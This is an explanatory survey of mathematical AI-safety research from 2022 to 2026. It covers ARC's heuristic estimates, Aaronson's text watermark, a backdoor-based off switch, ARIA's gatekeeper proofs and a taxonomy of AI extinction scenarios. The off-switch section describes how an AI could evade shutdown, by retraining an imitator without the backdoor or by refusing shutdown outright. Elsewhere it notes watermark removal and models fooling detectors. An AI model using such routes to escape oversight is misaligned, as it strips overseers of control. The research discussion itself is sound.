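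If a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, we would expect only about one scrambled pattern to break the rule, so the chance that the circuit is special is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept every special circuit of this type and may accept the others too.

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that is special by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. ARC wrote that a counterexample might lead it to change direction and give up its belief that networks have explanations; few alignment researchers have named a mathematical result that would count so clearly against their own agenda.

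Even a proof of the conjecture would establish only that short advice exists, not that anyone can find it. The behavior of real networks also depends on facts about the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events that no analysis of its weights can explain, so ARC has to accept some regularities in the training data as given. But if ARC also accepted as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it would miss the kind of deception it is looking for.

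### Is a good guess good enough?

Mathematicians had argued about standards of evidence long before ARC. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn complained that speculative work, much of it influenced by physics, was spreading through a field unprepared for it. They compared speculation to theoretical physics and proof to experiment. They accepted that speculation could be valuable, but thought it "mathematically unethical" to blur the line between casual reasoning and proof.

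In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston objected that a single scale from speculation to rigour leaves out much of what mathematicians do. One contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* rejected the comparison with physics and preferred the word "speculative". According to *How Are Programs Found?* (2016), another contributor was reminded of how the mathematical establishment had shunned great intuitive mathematicians such as Henri Poincaré.

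Jaffe and Quinn's complaint mostly doesn't apply to ARC's programme, because ARC labels its estimates as estimates and is trying to write down the rules for making them. But mathematicians can leave a conjecture open until somebody proves it. ARC doesn't expect anyone ever to find proofs about large networks, and developers will have to decide without them whether to release a model.

Ilya Sutskever argued that "we tried it and it worked" isn't good enough for safety. He persuaded Aaronson, whose former students include Christiano, that what can be proved suddenly matters immensely, "even when that lags far behind what's plausibly true". This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't obviously favour heuristic arguments, which also give up proof. Aaronson nevertheless liked what he had seen of ARC's research, and some of his students were working closely with ARC.

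Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that if a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, this is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument would be, because a heuristic argument might leave out a key consideration. Heuristic arguments have the advantage when failures are very rare. A thousand successes could easily occur with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and it would take about 2^256 samples to distinguish a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512).

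The most worrying objection to heuristic arguments is that someone can mislead an estimator using only valid ones. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 10,000 unknown numbers, each +1 or −1 with no pattern. The best estimate is 0, and the true total is probably between −200 and 200. Someone who wants a high estimate could show the estimator only the numbers that are +1, which would raise the estimate to about 5,000. A proof doesn't have this weakness, because its conclusion holds no matter who chose it.

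Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose a third of the numbers are 2 and the rest are −1, so they average zero. One debater reveals 2s and the other reveals −1s. After 1,000 turns each, the estimate of the sum is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, though neither debater has said anything false. Christiano and colleagues constructed an infinite sum with a finite value for which a debate like this drives the estimate to infinity.

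They replied that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody picked the arguments to mislead, and that otherwise we have to consider how the arguments were chosen. The failures they knew of all involved "poorly behaved" quantities. For something like the number of twin primes, they expected a good estimator to stay close to the right answer once it had the right argument, whatever other arguments an adversary added. They wrote that the whole project would be in question if ordinary quantities had the same problem.

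This seems reasonable for number theory, where nobody gains much from a wrong estimate. It is less reassuring for AI, because a developer who wants to release a model has a motive to stop looking once the arguments are favourable. An automatic search for explanations might remove the human motive, but ARC would still have to make sure the search didn't bias the estimate. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how the agenda has since moved towards more concrete problems, based on a *matching sampling principle*. This principle compares estimates made from a network's weights with estimates made by running the network, using the same amount of computing.

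## Theorists who took safety posts at AI labs, 2022–2026

Christiano left OpenAI and went on to do theory at ARC. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, who had taught Christiano at MIT, joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Other well-known theorists have since taken similar posts, including a Fields Medalist. The labs they joined do mostly experimental work, so it wasn't obvious what a theorist would do there.

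### Aaronson looks for a question

Aaronson had known people in AI safety since about 2006 but had stayed out of the field. In a 2023 interview with Filan, he explained that scientists need either a clear mathematical theory or experiments to find out when they are wrong, and he had thought alignment had neither. He changed his mind when systems like GPT-3 gave researchers something real to test their ideas on.

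Scott Aaronson's job at OpenAI began with comments on his blog, where readers asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety group, saw this and wrote to him. In *OpenAI!*, a blog post from June 2022, Aaronson recalls that some people suspected the company only wanted to be able to say he worked there. He answered that he couldn't prove them wrong and that people would have to judge him by his work.

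OpenAI asked him to think about the theoretical foundations of safety. He considered three projects:

- how to learn in a dangerous environment, where one wrong query might kill you;
- what it means to explain a network's output, and how hard such explanations are to compute;
- how a weak agent could check the behaviour of a stronger one.

OpenAI was especially keen on the third, largely because Christiano had convinced people there that interactive proofs were a good model for alignment. Aaronson never got this beyond an analogy. The theorems require an exact definition of the claim to be checked, which exists for "White can force a win at chess" but not for "this AI loves humanity." In their weekly calls, Sutskever would praise whatever Aaronson had done and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of goodness.

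Aaronson had also hoped to help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But its best methods came from trial and error and had no theoretical guarantee of working, and OpenAI had hundreds of engineers who were better at that kind of work than he was.

So he asked instead how people would misuse the company's models. Students would hand in machine-written essays, and others would produce propaganda, spam and impersonations. Trolls on his blog were impersonating people at the time. All of these uses depend on hiding that a machine wrote the text, which led him to a question he could answer, how to tell whether a machine wrote something. Teachers began asking the same question a few months later, when ChatGPT came out.

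### How the watermark works

OpenAI could have kept a log of everything its models wrote and let people search it, but someone might have used the searches to find out what other customers were doing. It could also have trained a second model to recognise machine-written text. Existing detectors made mistakes, such as attributing parts of the Bible to a chatbot, and they are also likely to get worse as language models get better at writing like people.

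Aaronson's solution was to hide a statistical signal in the text. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark replaces the random choice with one that only looks random:

1. The model gives each candidate token a probability p, as usual.
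2. The software takes the last four tokens of the text together with the candidate, and uses a secret key to turn these five tokens into a number r between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, r looks random.
3. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p).

Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and their values of r are 0.5 and 0.8:

```
first token:   0.5^(1/0.7) = 0.5^1.43 ≈ 0.37
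second token:  0.8^(1/0.3) = 0.8^3.33 ≈ 0.48
```

The second token wins, although the model gave it a lower probability. Over many choices, the first token still wins 70% of the time. It wins whenever the second token's r is below the first token's r raised to the power 3/7. If both numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance of this is the average value of r^(3/7), which is 1/(1 + 3/7) = 0.7. Likewise, for any number of candidates and any probabilities, each token wins with the probability the model gave it.

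Aaronson's watermarking rule doesn't make the writing worse, because a reader without the key can't distinguish its word choices from ordinary random ones. This surprised some of the people he explained it to. The more obvious method is to make certain words slightly more likely, which makes the writing slightly worse. With Aaronson's rule, the same prompt always gets the same answer unless the software mixes in some real randomness.

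The detector doesn't know the prompt, so it can't work out the probabilities. But anyone with the key can calculate r for every token in the text, and then add up

```
score = sum of ln(1/(1 − r))
```

Tokens with a high r add the most. In the example, the winning token adds 1.61, while the other would have added only 0.69. Text without the watermark scores 1 per token on average. If the model always had to choose between two equally likely tokens, watermarked text would average 1.5. After 400 tokens, the totals would be about 400 and 600, typically give or take about 20, so they would be easy to tell apart. After 16 tokens, they would be about 16 and 24, give or take 4, and mistakes would be common.

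Aaronson proved how much text the detector needs in general. Let δ be the average *entropy* per token, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next, and let α be the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Then

```
number of tokens needed grows like (1/δ²) × log(1/α)
```

Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles the amount of text needed to detect a watermark, but halving the entropy quadruples it. If someone asks a model for the first 200 prime numbers, its output can hardly vary, which leaves almost no room for a watermark.

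### What became of it

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, which Aaronson said seemed to work very well. The watermark could survive light editing because changing one word affects only the groups of five tokens that contain it, so most of the score remains if the changes are far enough apart. But Aaronson didn't know how to stop a student from removing the watermark by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program, or by having a weaker model paraphrase the essay.

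Aaronson also had to decide who should have the key to the watermark. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text, but cheats could keep editing until the detector no longer flagged their work, and a rival could forge the watermark on something vile to make it look like the work of OpenAI's model. If OpenAI kept it secret, the police would have to take the company's word about whether its model had helped a terrorist. Ideally, one key would insert the watermark and a separate public key would detect it, but Aaronson didn't know how to do that at the time.

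OpenAI never deployed the watermark. In comments on his blog in 2025, Aaronson said this was partly because the company feared losing customers. That fear makes sense, because a watermark mostly benefits people who read the text, such as teachers, while paying customers can switch to a competitor that doesn't use one. Better mathematics would not have changed those incentives. Google DeepMind deployed a very similar watermark, SynthID, but people had to apply for access to the detector, which limited its use.

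The watermark is good applied mathematics, but it has little to do with alignment in the sense of getting a system to do what its users intend, since a chatbot that writes a student's essay is already doing that. Aaronson would rather start with a problem that is "more annoying than existential", and he argued that anyone who can't prevent today's misuse has little hope of controlling something much smarter. That is a reasonable defence of working on current models in general, but a weaker defence of the watermark. He could prove things about the watermark because he treated the model as a black box and put a "cryptographic wrapper" around it, so the proof doesn't help anyone understand the model.

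He used the general training of a theoretical computer scientist rather than quantum computing. This included knowing about pseudorandom functions, finding the right way to state a problem, and proving how a quantity grows.

### A hidden off switch

Aaronson's other idea from that year is closer to alignment. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir had proved that someone can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks and make it extremely hard to find, even for a person who has all the weights, because finding it would mean solving the *planted clique* problem. In this problem, any two guests at a huge party know each other with probability 1/2, except that the host has secretly invited a group who all know one another. The task is to find that group from a list of who knows whom, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this if the group is small enough.

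The cryptographers saw such backdoors as a danger, but Aaronson suggested that developers could plant one as an off switch. A secret input would put the AI into a safe mode, and neither the AI nor a thief who had copied its weights could find and remove the switch.

Aaronson saw several ways round a backdoor used as an off switch. Someone could train a new model to imitate the old one, without the backdoor. An AI that did this to escape its own off switch would have to make sure the new model shared its goals, so it would face the alignment problem itself. An AI could also give itself a rule never to carry out a shutdown for any reason, so the hidden behaviour would have to be something the AI sometimes does anyway. The methods Goldwasser later developed with Shafer and others for removing backdoors without finding them could also remove an off switch, in the cases they cover. The original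 proof applied only to networks with two layers, and Aaronson offered the off switch as a direction for research.

### The group in Austin

By spring 2025 Aaronson had left OpenAI and was starting a research group on theoretical computer science for alignment. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists $1,650,000 over three years for his work at the University of Texas at Austin. He already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates, and was looking for postdocs. The group would study interpretability, backdoors, and how models behave on inputs unlike their training data.

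He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring problems in theoretical computer science. This seems a sensible response to his time at OpenAI, where he spent months looking for a question that suited him. Public accounts of the group have so far covered its people and plans more than its results.

One commenter worried that theorists were choosing topics to look important next to the engineers, and asked why proofs should help with safety at all. Aaronson replied, in part, that he had never been much of a software engineer, so if he didn't contribute theory, he could probably offer only moral philosophy or political advocacy. This is a reason for him to try theory, but it doesn't show that the field should expect much from it.

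### Barak and Irving

Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist known for his work in cryptography and complexity, joined OpenAI in 2024. In 2001, he and six colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that having its code is no more useful than being able to run it. His published safety work at OpenAI has been largely experimental, although the 2001 result sounds relevant to finding hidden behaviour in networks. He co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which describes how to teach a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. Barak worked on this much as other machine-learning researchers do. OpenAI used the method on its reasoning models, so it reached users, unlike Aaronson's theorem.

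Geoffrey Irving was already at OpenAI when he helped propose debate in 2018. He has since worked at Google DeepMind and in the British government, and all three jobs involved much besides theory. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she kept finding ways for liars to win and changing the rules to stop them, until she got stuck on obfuscated arguments. His later theorems address that problem, which came out of her experiments.

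At DeepMind, Irving worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned fairly well not to say racist things when answering factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving says he has long been less confident than many people at the labs that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. He remembers disagreeing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He accepts that better models generalise better, but doesn't think anyone should rely on that once models are smarter than their supervisors.

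Irving then became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, mainly because he wanted to influence policy. He found that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Foreign officials took outside groups' research more seriously when the institute presented it along with its own than they would have if those groups had approached them directly. He advised many research teams and continued to work on debate theorems. He left for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, where he is chief scientist.

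He thinks the labs do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for so long. Debate, his own subject, is a good example of what experiments can miss. When current models debate each other, their accuracy falls sharply after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Experiments with these models therefore can't yet show how a long debate between much stronger ones would go, which is the case his theorems are about. He doesn't claim that theory has settled the question either, since nobody has a method of this kind that provably works at any scale.

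### Tsimerman

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal. At a press conference afterwards, he said he was joining OpenAI. Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman took leave from the university to work on safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he had told the Toronto Star that AI safety was the most important question of our time and that a machine-learning lab was the best place for him to work on it.

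Tsimerman also expected his old job to disappear. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist. In May, OpenAI's AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem posed by Paul Erdős that Tsimerman had worked on. (In 2023 Aaronson had suggested Erdős's problems as a possible alarm, since people can recognise a superhuman solution when they see one.) Tsimerman has said that he most enjoys being the first to solve hard problems in mathematics. The notes to his interview on the podcast TOE describe him as grieving even as he made the move.

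His earlier work on AI risk contains no theorems. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask "But how?" (Critch is the former MIRI researcher who proved the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.) They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill:

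| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy, farming stops being profitable, and people starve |
| States | Drone fleets with fixed "red lines" retaliate against each other until a border incident becomes a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease, having vaccinated its own staff |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity to end uses AI to bring it about |
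| AI itself | AI systems kill people on purpose |

Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario in the first of five categories that it fits, so the categories cover everything and don't overlap, like the cases in a mathematical proof. This arrangement proves little beyond the conclusion that humanity has to avoid all five, which they themselves call a tautology. The stories make extinction easier to imagine without showing how likely it is. They deliberately offer no solutions, because any solution gives somebody the power to prevent these disasters, and who should have that power is a political question.

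Tsimerman has more specific hopes for mathematics. He wants to use it to understand how systems of many AI agents behave and to prove that they won't act in unintended ways. Cohen mentions formal language and verification methods. Tsimerman won the medal with different methods, largely for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a geometric space contains very many points with special arithmetical properties, there must be a geometric reason. ARC similarly believes that surprising regularities in neural networks have explanations. But the proof of André–Oort relies on the detailed structure of particular spaces, and nobody has found anything comparable in a trained network.

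Luca Ambrogioni, a machine-learning professor, joked that hiring Tsimerman for this was like hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. That is a little unfair, because Tsimerman has changed fields successfully before. He took tools he had learned from André–Oort into Hodge theory, another branch of geometry, and used them with two colleagues to prove a conjecture from the 1970s. But in that case he already had tools that worked in the new field, and it isn't clear which of his tools he can use in AI.

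Tsimerman had been at OpenAI for only a few months by December 2026, and his public work since joining has mostly been to get others involved. He welcomed an open letter in which employees of AI companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. In a TIME opinion piece on 1 December, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), he made the case for mathematics to a general audience. In September he became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester to work with AI researchers. It also plans to bypass peer review to publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician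 races to help establish safe superintelligence*. As a Fields medallist, Tsimerman is unusually well placed to persuade professors to put their own research aside, and doing so may contribute more than any theorem he proves at OpenAI.

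## Category theory and formal methods in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2023–2026

Tsimerman hopes to prove that AI systems won't act in unintended ways. When he joined OpenAI, the British government had spent two years paying mathematicians to attempt something similar. The British effort began with David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), he argued that tests would not be reliable enough for AI that can exploit situations beyond human experience. He also noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods.

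The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. That is roughly twenty times the grant MIRI received after its work on logical induction. ARIA promised numerical safety guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Dalrymple and his co-authors named the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Its three components are a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called this arrangement a "gatekeeper", because an AI system would go into use only after passing the check. Another AI could find the proof without needing to be trusted, because it would supply a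 *proof certificate* containing enough information for a simple program to confirm the result.

### A water tank

Suppose an AI controls the valves of a water tank and has to keep the water near a target level. Evenly spaced marks on the side of the tank show how far the water is from that level.

In one possible world model, if the AI sets the valves correctly, the level moves one mark towards the target each minute, or stays at the target if it is already there. But each minute, with a probability of at most 10%, a change in demand moves the level one mark further away instead. This probability can vary from minute to minute in any way within that limit.

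Under the specification, a level that starts at the target must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching eight marks above or below it within the next day.

The certificate could be a formula that gives every situation a score:

```
score = 9^(marks from target) + 0.8 × (minutes left in the day)
```

The verifier has to check three facts about it:

1. The score starts at 1 + 0.8 × 1,440 = 1,153.
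2. It never rises on average. Away from the target, the first term is multiplied by at most 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1 on average. At the target, the first term rises from 1 to at most 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 on average, but the second term falls by 0.8.
3. Eight marks away, the score is at least 9⁸ = 43,046,721.

If we stop the clock as soon as the level gets eight marks away, the average final score is at most 1,153. That average is also at least 43,046,721 × q, where q is the probability that the level gets that far. So q is at most 1,153/43,046,721, or about 1 in 37,000, and the controller passes. If the limit were seven marks, the same argument would give a bound of only 1 in 4,100, and the gatekeeper would reject the controller.

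Mathematicians call a score like this a *supermartingale*. It takes some ingenuity to find one, but checking it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

The verifier also has to confirm that the AI sets the valves correctly at every level, including those between marks. ARC had decided that useful proofs about large networks were unrealistic. Dalrymple's answer was to train the controller to be easy to verify, for instance by compressing it or by feeding cases where it broke the specification back into its training. Another option, which requires no proof about the network itself, is to keep a simple backup controller. Before each action, a program checks that the backup could still bring the tank back to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

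### From one tank to many

A waterworks with ten tanks is much harder to check as a single system. If each tank has 15 safe levels, together they have about 577 billion combinations. Engineers therefore prove something about each tank separately and then combine the results. Suppose each tank drains into the next:

```
Upper tank: if its inflow is normal, its level and outflow stay normal,
            except with probability a
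Lower tank: if its inflow is normal, its level and outflow stay normal,
            except with probability b
Together:   if the upper tank's inflow is normal, both levels stay normal,
            except with probability a + b
```

The upper tank's outflow is the lower tank's inflow, so the first guarantee supplies the assumption for the second. The rule works even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If each tank has a failure probability of 1 in 37,000, three in a row meet the specification with a total of about 1 in 12,400, but four exceed its limit with a total of about 1 in 9,300.

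This is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, and it gets harder if a pump also sends water from the lower tank back to the upper one. "Each tank is safe if the other one is" doesn't prove that either is safe, since both could fail together. The argument works if each tank's behaviour in one minute depends only on the other's behaviour in earlier minutes. Both tanks start out safe, so the proof can proceed minute by minute. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that designing suitable guarantees for the parts is much harder than using existing ones.

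Category theory is the general study of how things connect. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, and an arrow from X to Y followed by one from Y to Z must always give an arrow from X to Z. Here the objects could be kinds of water flow and the arrows could be tanks. A *functor* translates one category into another and respects these connections, so translating the whole gives the same result as translating the parts and then joining them. An engineer would like the translation from systems to guarantees to work this way. (With the tanks it only nearly does, because a + b may overstate the risk.)

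Dalrymple wanted category theory because real systems mix several kinds of model. A row of water tanks doesn't require it, and computer scientists were already using assume-guarantee reasoning in the 1980s. But in a real water system, engineers might describe the water with differential equations, the demand as a random process and the control software as a sequence of discrete steps, while the controller is a neural network. Dalrymple wanted a framework in which people could express all of these models and join them together, rather than have ARIA pick one modelling language and force everything into it.

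In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the programme's plan, Ammann still calls category theory a "bet". Her model for success, which is very ambitious for a programme that ends in 2027, is Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of relational databases, on which an industry later grew.

Dalrymple's list of questions for mathematicians included how to get "global safety from local safety". In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both had ARIA funding, published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. A Lyapunov function is similar to the tank's score. It falls as a system runs, which proves that the system settles down. Control engineers have long used such functions, so in this case at least the abstract mathematics applies to a tool they recognise.

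### What ARIA funded

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection.

| Area in 2024 | Objection | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: modelling languages, software and a proof checker | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification wouldn't be competitive | Cancelled it in November 2025 |
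| Applications | Nobody would use it | Turned it towards cybersecurity in 2026 |

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, which together were supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages that everyone else would use. Most of the project leaders worked at universities, but Capucci and the philosopher David Corfield were independent researchers. Sam Staton at Oxford worked on probability in the language of categories, Mirco Giacobbe in Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, and Kosoy on learning theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* page marks at least seven of the 22 projects as closed, including Kosoy's.

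ARIA set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and its user interface, with a decision after a year on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. ARIA also funded 15 smaller projects outside the programme, with up to £500,000 each. Its *Safeguarded AI clarification questions* page lists one on formalising ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

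Nine teams received money to prepare applications, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. The drug company AstraZeneca was among the organisations involved, according to the newsletter *March April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI.

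This is useful groundwork, but it is far from a working controller with a guarantee. Dalrymple had wanted the programme to end with an organisation running such a controller in production. That now looks unlikely by the end of 2027, because ARIA has since cancelled the second phase of funding for physical systems.

### Why the plan changed

The original plan depended on persuading AI developers around the world to use gatekeepers. Dalrymple explained why with a simple game between two developers, in which 1 is the value of winning the race with ordinary AI and no disaster, and 0 is a disaster. If the programme succeeded, he estimated these average payoffs for a developer:

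| | The other uses gatekeepers | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Use gatekeepers** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Don't** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is being cautious or racing. Gatekeepers therefore had to be good enough, and well enough known, for developers to expect each other to use them.

The numbers are based on a 50% chance of disaster with ordinary AI and 0.6% with gatekeepers. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident assumption, not as a forecast. If the true risk from ordinary AI is low enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and developers won't use gatekeepers even if they expect others to.

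ARIA dropped the machine-learning area first. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, and its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set an application deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said AI had advanced faster than he expected. He thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the money to tooling. This looks like a good decision, since AI agents were writing very long machine-checked proofs within a year.

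Faster progress also undermined the wider plan. ARIA concluded that developers would release dangerous AI openly, and a gatekeeper cannot protect against an AI that somebody runs without one. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Under the new plan, which she published in May 2026, the programme aims to make society harder to attack, starting with its software.

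The new plan has less to do with alignment, because verified software protects people from a hostile AI without making any AI better behaved. Ammann also admits that how much AI can help the programme "depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. The programme therefore relies partly on others to solve alignment, a problem it once hoped to help solve.

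### Is the model right?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that proving a system safe is easier than accurately modelling the world it operates in. In the tank example, suppose that changes in demand push the level away from the target 20% of the time, instead of the 10% assumed in the model. The proof would still be valid for the modelled tank, but the real tank's level would get eight marks away on about one day in 100, a hundred times more often than the specification allows.

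A pipe could also burst, or somebody could open a valve by hand, and neither event is in the model. This problem is much worse when the AI deals with people. Dalrymple's 2023 document listed as a core belief that researchers would eventually build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". Anyone who doubts this has little reason to expect proofs to make a general-purpose AI safe.

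The specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple's example formula requires that, with probability above 99.99%, the AI harms nobody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Somebody still has to define "harmed", and the world model has to predict what would have happened without the AI. The formula also doesn't cover harm the AI does to people who would have been harmed anyway.

Dalrymple's plan addresses this in several ways. The easiest is the choice of problems: he wanted applications where scientists already understand the subject and the difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts", as with balancing an electricity grid. That seems sensible, but it leaves out most of what people fear from advanced AI, such as manipulation or a struggle for power.

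He also wanted models that allow for ignorance, as the 10% ceiling does, and software that compares the model with what actually happens. If each minute has a 10% chance of being bad, a tank should have about 30 bad minutes in five hours. At 20%, it would have about 60, and an operator would probably notice the difference before the tank overflowed. This works well when a number in the model is wrong, but it is much less useful for a burst pipe, which may give no warning.

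AI would help experts write the models, and people would review every change. Dalrymple suggested limiting this AI to roughly human ability, while allowing the AI that searched for proofs to be far more capable. The distinction makes sense because people have to catch false models themselves, whereas a small program can catch a false proof.

So far people have mostly argued about gatekeepers in the abstract. In a reply to Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, Quinn Dougherty, who works on this kind of AI, suggested building some for toy problems. He had once asked for funding to do this in Minecraft. Researchers could then practise writing specifications and try to break the guarantees, and so find out cheaply which of these objections matter most.

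### Verified software

The objection is weaker for software, because people wrote the system and its behaviour is mostly determined by logic. In its call for proposals *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), ARIA argues that an attacker who can only send bits through wires has limited options. If engineers can specify how the program may behave and prove that it never does anything else, this attacker has no vulnerability left to exploit.

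The main obstacle to formal verification has been the amount of work it takes. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this work. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny but only 27% of those in Lean.

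ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents, which could help directly with AI safety. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying something, a separate team spends a week trying to break it, and the first team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

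The programme includes the attacking team because a specification may be incomplete and its assumptions may fail in practice, as ARIA acknowledges. The objection about models therefore still applies, but the team now tests the model every two months. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with a supplier. ARIA estimates that attacks of the kind proofs could stop account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

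### What mathematicians had to learn

Category theorists could join this programme without learning much about machine learning, because in the theory a neural network is just a continuous function. They did have to learn what engineers use as evidence of safety, such as supermartingales and Lyapunov functions, and how to handle uncertainty that can't be described by known probabilities.

One of the programme's early problems was how to reason about programs that combine chance with an opponent's choices. Suppose a program flips a coin and an opponent chooses heads or tails. If the opponent chooses before the flip, the two match half the time. If the opponent chooses afterwards, they can match every time. In a program that involves only chance, swapping two steps that don't depend on each other changes nothing. With an opponent, the order matters, which makes programs much harder to reason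 about. A workshop in December 2023 asked for a theory that avoids this. The participants had a good starting point, because programming-language theorists and Kosoy and Appel had separately arrived at almost the same way of combining chance with worst-case choices.

ARIA also asked the theorists for definitions that a programmer could implement and a computer could store, update and check. Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, and he expected them to change problems every few months if necessary. Pure mathematicians, used to spending years on questions of their own choosing, may have found this harder to adjust to than any new mathematics.

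By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tooling, including theory. It was still accepting proposals in November, but only from teams that could build and verify security software. A category theorist who wanted to join then would have needed programming skills or collaborators who had them.

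## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, 2025–2026

By 2024 ARC had given up on proofs about large networks and was looking for a general theory of heuristic explanation, but it had no agreed standard for when a method was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. It has since beaten this kind of sampling on wide networks with random weights, but not on a trained network with 432 weights.

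### A one-in-10^18 catastrophe

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, starts from a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a detector, perhaps out of existing AI systems, that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe and train the model to behave well on them. The two big problems with this plan are that a clever model might fool the detector and that a search relying on random inputs may never find a catastrophe if catastrophes are rare.

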